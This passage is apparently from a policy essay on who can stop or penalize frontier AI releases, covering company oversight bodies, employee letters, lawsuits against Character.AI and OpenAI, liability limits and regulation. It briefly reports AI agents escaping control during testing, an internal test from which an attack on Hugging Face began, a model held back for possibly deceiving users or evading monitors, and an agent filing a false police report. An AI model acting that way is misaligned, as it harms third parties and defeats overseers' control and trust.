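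Evaluators may be intrusive, but they needn't delay any sales, whereas a limit on progress would delay many. Amodei wants a coordinated limit partly so that developers can do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". However, competitors that agree to delay their products may break competition law, and Amodei says some forms of coordination will need government support.

OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk responded favourably to a call for a slowdown, and the heads of several of the largest AI companies soon supported one, according to *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026). Their support is weak evidence of what they would sacrifice, because a chief executive risks little by endorsing a joint slowdown that may never happen. Amazon and Microsoft likewise risked little by asking Congress for a facial recognition law.

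Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questioned whether the industry should police itself and pointed out that Amodei's company, Anthropic, was winning the race he wanted to slow. A limit on everyone's progress could help Anthropic keep its lead, but it would also hurt the company, whose plans depend on improving its models quickly. The motive for proposing limits matters less if outsiders write and check them.

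In November, Amodei set out principles for a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and would limit how fast companies could use AI to improve AI. One idea was to make a developer wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The wait would apply to internal use, which a developer could otherwise continue even if it chose not to sell the model. People outside Anthropic responded coolly to the proposals, according to Terry (2026) in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*.

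OpenAI and Anthropic have each shown that they can briefly delay some training without waiting for rivals. They say they can't, on their own, slow down for long enough to let a rival overtake them. DuPont had the same problem with CFCs, but it had a profitable substitute ready, and the AI developers may not.

Amodei makes one promise that doesn't depend on anyone else. He believes AI can be built safely, and writes that if Anthropic came to believe otherwise, "we would stop". He gives no test for reaching that conclusion.

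## Who can stop a release, and who can make releasing costly?

Amodei's promise that Anthropic "would stop" is worth more if somebody can hold the company to it. Johnson & Johnson's chairman had the authority to accept the loss from recalling Tylenol, and outsiders could have made delaying the recall expensive. AI developers have more elaborate arrangements for overruling their executives than Johnson & Johnson had, but few people have seen these arrangements work.

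### Who decides inside the company

Executives normally decide whether to release a model. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and the company's leaders make the final decision. Anthropic's scaling policy has given the decision to the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer". Google DeepMind's framework refers dangerous models to councils of Google staff.

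OpenAI has the body with the clearest power to overrule its executives. When the company restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware insisted that a nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, keep the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. On safety and security, those directors may consider only OpenAI's mission of making advanced AI benefit humanity, not shareholders' profits. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it, according to the Delaware announcement carried in WGMD's *DE Attorney General Kathy Jennings Completes Review of OpenAI Recapitalization*.

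The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026, during Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that the committee had formally requested a delay twice and had caused other delays by asking for more information. He said nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that monitors the restructuring, welcomed the testimony but noted that the public does not know when or why the committee acted. There is no public record of the committee cancelling a model.

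The campaign doubts that the committee could stand up to the company in a serious dispute. Its members are part-time, and there is no public sign that it has its own staff. In September every foundation director except Kolter also sat on the company's board. OpenAI had agreed to have a second independent director within a year of restructuring (Delaware News, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025), but had not yet named one. One of the groups behind the campaign is helping to sue OpenAI, so the campaign is not neutral, but anyone can check the board memberships.

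The committee's power to halt a release also can't prevent harm that occurs before release, as in the Hugging Face attack, which began in an internal test. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI staff had linked suspicious activity to that test in June and advised that stopping it "was not required". The committee oversees development as well as release, so it could have objected, but its part-time directors can act only on what staff tell them.

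Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has less direct power over a release. Its trustees elect most of the board and are entitled to advance notice of certain major decisions, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). They cannot veto a launch. They could replace directors who insisted on releasing a dangerous model, but it might already be on sale by then.

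According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the company's directors may give up profit for safety in release decisions, but they may also choose not to. OpenAI's rule is stricter as written because it forbids directors to consider profit at all.

*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a critical forum post, points out that a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The share structure in Anthropic's prospectus may reduce that danger. If the founders' 50.1% of the votes counts in such a decision, outside investors can't weaken the trust without the founders' support. In that case, the trust is a weak check on the founders. It is not publicly known to have stopped a launch.

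Google DeepMind has no foundation or trust above it. It belongs to Alphabet, where founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold just over half the shareholder votes. DeepMind's leaders spent years negotiating for more legal independence, but Google ended the talks in 2021 without granting it. None of DeepMind's safety councils is publicly known to have blocked a release. Of the frontier AI developers, Alphabet can best afford to lose sales, but its safety staff seem to have the least independent power to make it give up sales.

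A board with full legal authority may still be unable to enforce its decisions. In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days.

### What employees can do

Many of those employees were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Staff who own shares in a company bear some of the cost when it gives up revenue for safety, so they won't always push it to do so.

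The July 2026 letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, is the broadest evidence of what employees want. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatures on the day of publication, and a day later there were more than 1,200. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026) reproduces a count of 546 signatures from Anthropic (9.8% of its staff), 350 from OpenAI (3.3%) and 199 from Google and DeepMind (1.9%). The percentages are rough because the staff totals came from LinkedIn.

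Nolan (2026) pointed out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the letter asked for the government's help but did not ask any company to slow down. The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, so employees who signed were hardly opposing management. The letter does suggest that executives who wanted to slow down would have some support from their staff.

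About 5% of Google's employees opposed Project Maven in 2018, a smaller share than the signatories at Anthropic. They got what they wanted, probably because they named one contract and some of them resigned over it. In 2026 nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees also made a specific demand, urging their employers to resist military pressure for looser limits on AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*. OpenAI still made its deal with the Pentagon, though stronger wording on surveillance was added later.

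Employees have the most influence when they are hard to replace and a rival would hire them. Their influence could shrink as AI does more of their work. They also see problems before outsiders do, and their warnings can reach courts. California's lawsuit against OpenAI quotes current and former employees on the risk of losing control of AI.

### Character.AI and the families who sued

Lawsuits have already changed what Character.AI sells. The company runs chatbots that play game heroes, celebrities and other characters. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024, minutes after talking to one of them. His mother sued that October. In December two Texas families sued, alleging among other things that a chatbot had suggested that killing one's parents could be a reasonable response to limits on screen time. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the Florida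 case go ahead.

On 29 October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 by 25 November, starting with a limit of two hours a day. The company said it acted partly because of questions from regulators, and the Federal Trade Commission was investigating it and six other companies, according to Nolan (2025), in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*. The day before the announcement, two senators had introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors.

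Character.AI said at the time that fewer than 10% of its roughly 20 million monthly users had given an age under 18. The true share may have been higher, because some children lie about their age. The company kept some of its teenage business, since teenagers could still make videos and stories with the characters. The cost was probably small compared with that of the lawsuits, several of which Character.AI and Google agreed to settle in January 2026.

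The ban came late, 20 months after Setzer's death and a year after the first lawsuit, and the company was under too much pressure for it to count as voluntary. Child safety advocates praised it but questioned how Character.AI would check ages, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025). Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several of the families, said it left in place the features that make users, including adults, emotionally dependent.

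Liability worked here partly because a chatbot, unlike Vioxx, leaves a transcript. The families still had to argue that the conversations caused the harm, but they could show a jury the exact messages their children had received from it.

### California against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over dangers in its testing rather than in a product it had sold. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of testing models without adequate monitoring though it knew they were dangerous, and of misleading the public about its precautions. It alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that the company refused to give investigators details of all the incidents.

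OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major developer has identified, and said the company took the problem seriously and would keep working with Bonta's office (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*). Bonta was still explaining the suit to the public a week after filing it (The News International, 2026, *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI*). The state's allegations remain unproven, and there is no sign of a ruling yet.

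A few nonprofits have sued several AI developers at once. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX as well as OpenAI, and cites incidents such as an AI agent sending a false report to the Philadelphia police. Under that law, private plaintiffs generally have to show that they lost money or property, but the state does not.

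The penalty in California's case depends on how a court counts violations. The unfair competition law allows up to $2,500 for each one. If each loss of control is a violation, 80 of them could bring a penalty of up to $200,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. If each misled customer is a violation, a million customers could bring one of up to $2.5 billion. A California appeals court accepted a high count in 2022, when it upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each of some 240,000 violations.

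The injunction could matter more than the penalty, because a judge who ordered OpenAI not to test models without better containment would restrict work inside the company as well as sales.

### Harm larger than the company

Lawsuits deter a company only up to the value of what it can lose. The economist Steven Shavell called this the "judgment-proof problem" in a 1986 paper. A firm with $10 million can't pay $100 million in damages, so its owners lose no more from a $100 million accident than from a $10 million one. They therefore spend too little on preventing the larger accident. They also have less reason to buy insurance, since they would be paying to cover losses that otherwise fall on other people.

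Suppose a developer worth $500 billion could remove a danger completely by delaying a model, at a cost of $2 billion. If the harm happens, a court is certain to hold the developer liable for all of it. The three dangers in this table have the same expected harm, but the company's expected loss differs greatly:

| Chance of harm | Size of harm | Expected harm | Developer's expected loss | Does the delay pay? |
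|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $100 billion | $10 billion | $10 billion | Yes |
| 1% | $1 trillion | $10 billion | $5 billion | Yes |
| 0.1% | $10 trillion | $10 billion | $0.5 billion | No |

Liability is weakest against the rarest and worst outcomes, because a company can't lose more than it is worth. A smaller company reaches that limit with a smaller disaster. If a company worth $100 billion faced a 1% chance of a disaster that would bankrupt it, its expected loss would be only $1 billion, so it would release the model if it expected to earn more than that.

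Whether a delay pays also depends on the legal standard. Suppose the delay would only halve the 1% danger. A company liable for any harm it causes would save 0.5% of its value by waiting, so it would need to be worth more than $400 billion for the delay to pay. A company liable only for carelessness could escape liability by waiting, if a court accepted the delay as reasonable care. It would then save the full 1%, and the delay would pay above $200 billion. Shavell showed that a negligence rule reduces the problem but does not remove it.

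Anthropic was valued at $965 billion in May, so its owners have plenty to lose. But most of that value is expected future profit, which would vanish after a catastrophe, leaving victims to claim against perhaps $130 billion in cash and whatever other assets could be sold. Nobody would be left to sue after human extinction, which Anthropic's own prospectus mentions.

The usual remedies are compulsory insurance and rules that apply before anyone is hurt. Insurers would struggle to cover $10 trillion, so rules are the remaining option.

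### What regulators can order

Officials have less power to stop a release than the number of new laws suggests:

| Law | Can officials stop a release? | Largest penalty | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, after finding a problem | 3% of the previous year's worldwide turnover, or €15 million if higher | Commission's enforcement powers since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | No | $1 million per violation | Since January 2026 |
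| New York's RAISE Act | No | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | From January 2027 |
| US export controls | In effect, by barring foreign users | Fines, or prison for wilful breaches | Yes, but not written for this purpose |

The EU law goes furthest of the three written for AI. Makers of the most powerful general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents. The European Commission can ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine it for refusing. But companies don't need the Commission's approval before they launch. A fine of 3% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue would be only about $140 million, but 3% of its 2026 revenue will be more than $1 billion, enough to affect a decision about a short delay.

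SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, to publish a report when they release a new model, and to report critical safety incidents to the state. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The RAISE Act has similar requirements. An earlier version of the act would have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the legislature dropped that ban in amendments agreed with the governor.

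A $1 million fine is tiny compared with the roughly $500 million in profit that a delay like Astra's might cost. The laws work mainly through publicity and by giving prosecutors a written promise that they can hold a company to.

Penalizing companies for breaking their safety frameworks can backfire. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53 and the EU's code of practice. Not For Private Gain calls it a watered-down version of the Preparedness Framework. The new framework leaves out the commitment to stop developing a model that reaches the Critical level, and it mostly covers models released outside the company. OpenAI can be penalized for breaking the new framework, so it has a reason to put its strictest promises elsewhere.

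The federal government has made the strongest intervention so far, without an AI licensing law to use. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the export control order against the two models as an escalation in how the United States uses those controls. Two weeks after the order, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre examined the model, and OpenAI released it widely on 9 July, 13 days after the preview. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) described the two sides as negotiating access case by case.

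OpenAI's delay was voluntary in much the same sense as many FDA recalls, because the company had watched the government shut off a rival's best model and could guess what might happen if it refused. But this kind of intervention is hard to rely on when the government is improvising. Developers can't plan around rules that nobody has written, and a different administration might not intervene at all. An order based on nationality also lets American staff keep using a dangerous model internally.

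### Are AI developers becoming like drug makers?

AI developers could now appear to face the kind of pressure that drug makers do. Government scientists test some models before release, attorneys general sue over poor precautions, and families sue over injuries. Anthropic's trust has also put Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, on Anthropic's board. Anthropic said he had overseen the development and approval of more than 35 medicines.

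Sceptics can reply that nearly all the pressure came after a visible incident. Families sued Character.AI after children were hurt, and California sued OpenAI after Hugging Face reported a break-in. On this view, outsiders will do little about a danger that hasn't yet harmed anyone.

The government can act before anyone reports serious harm from a model, as it did when it delayed GPT-5.6. But officials were worried about hacking, which a tester can demonstrate in an afternoon. It is much harder to show that a model would deceive its users or evade its monitors when it mattered. GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a model held back mainly for that kind of fault, and OpenAI made the decision itself.

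The comparison with drugs also fails because a drug maker can't sell a new medicine until the FDA approves it, while an AI developer can release a model unless regulators act to stop it. Approval doesn't guarantee safety, as Vioxx showed, but requiring it forces the company to produce evidence while the company still has a strong reason to want a clear answer.

Drug and AI regulation differ most before release. An American company that wants to test an unapproved drug on people must first apply to the FDA and wait 30 days, during which the agency can stop the trial. No American law requires an AI developer to ask permission before it gives hundreds of AI agents a hacking test.
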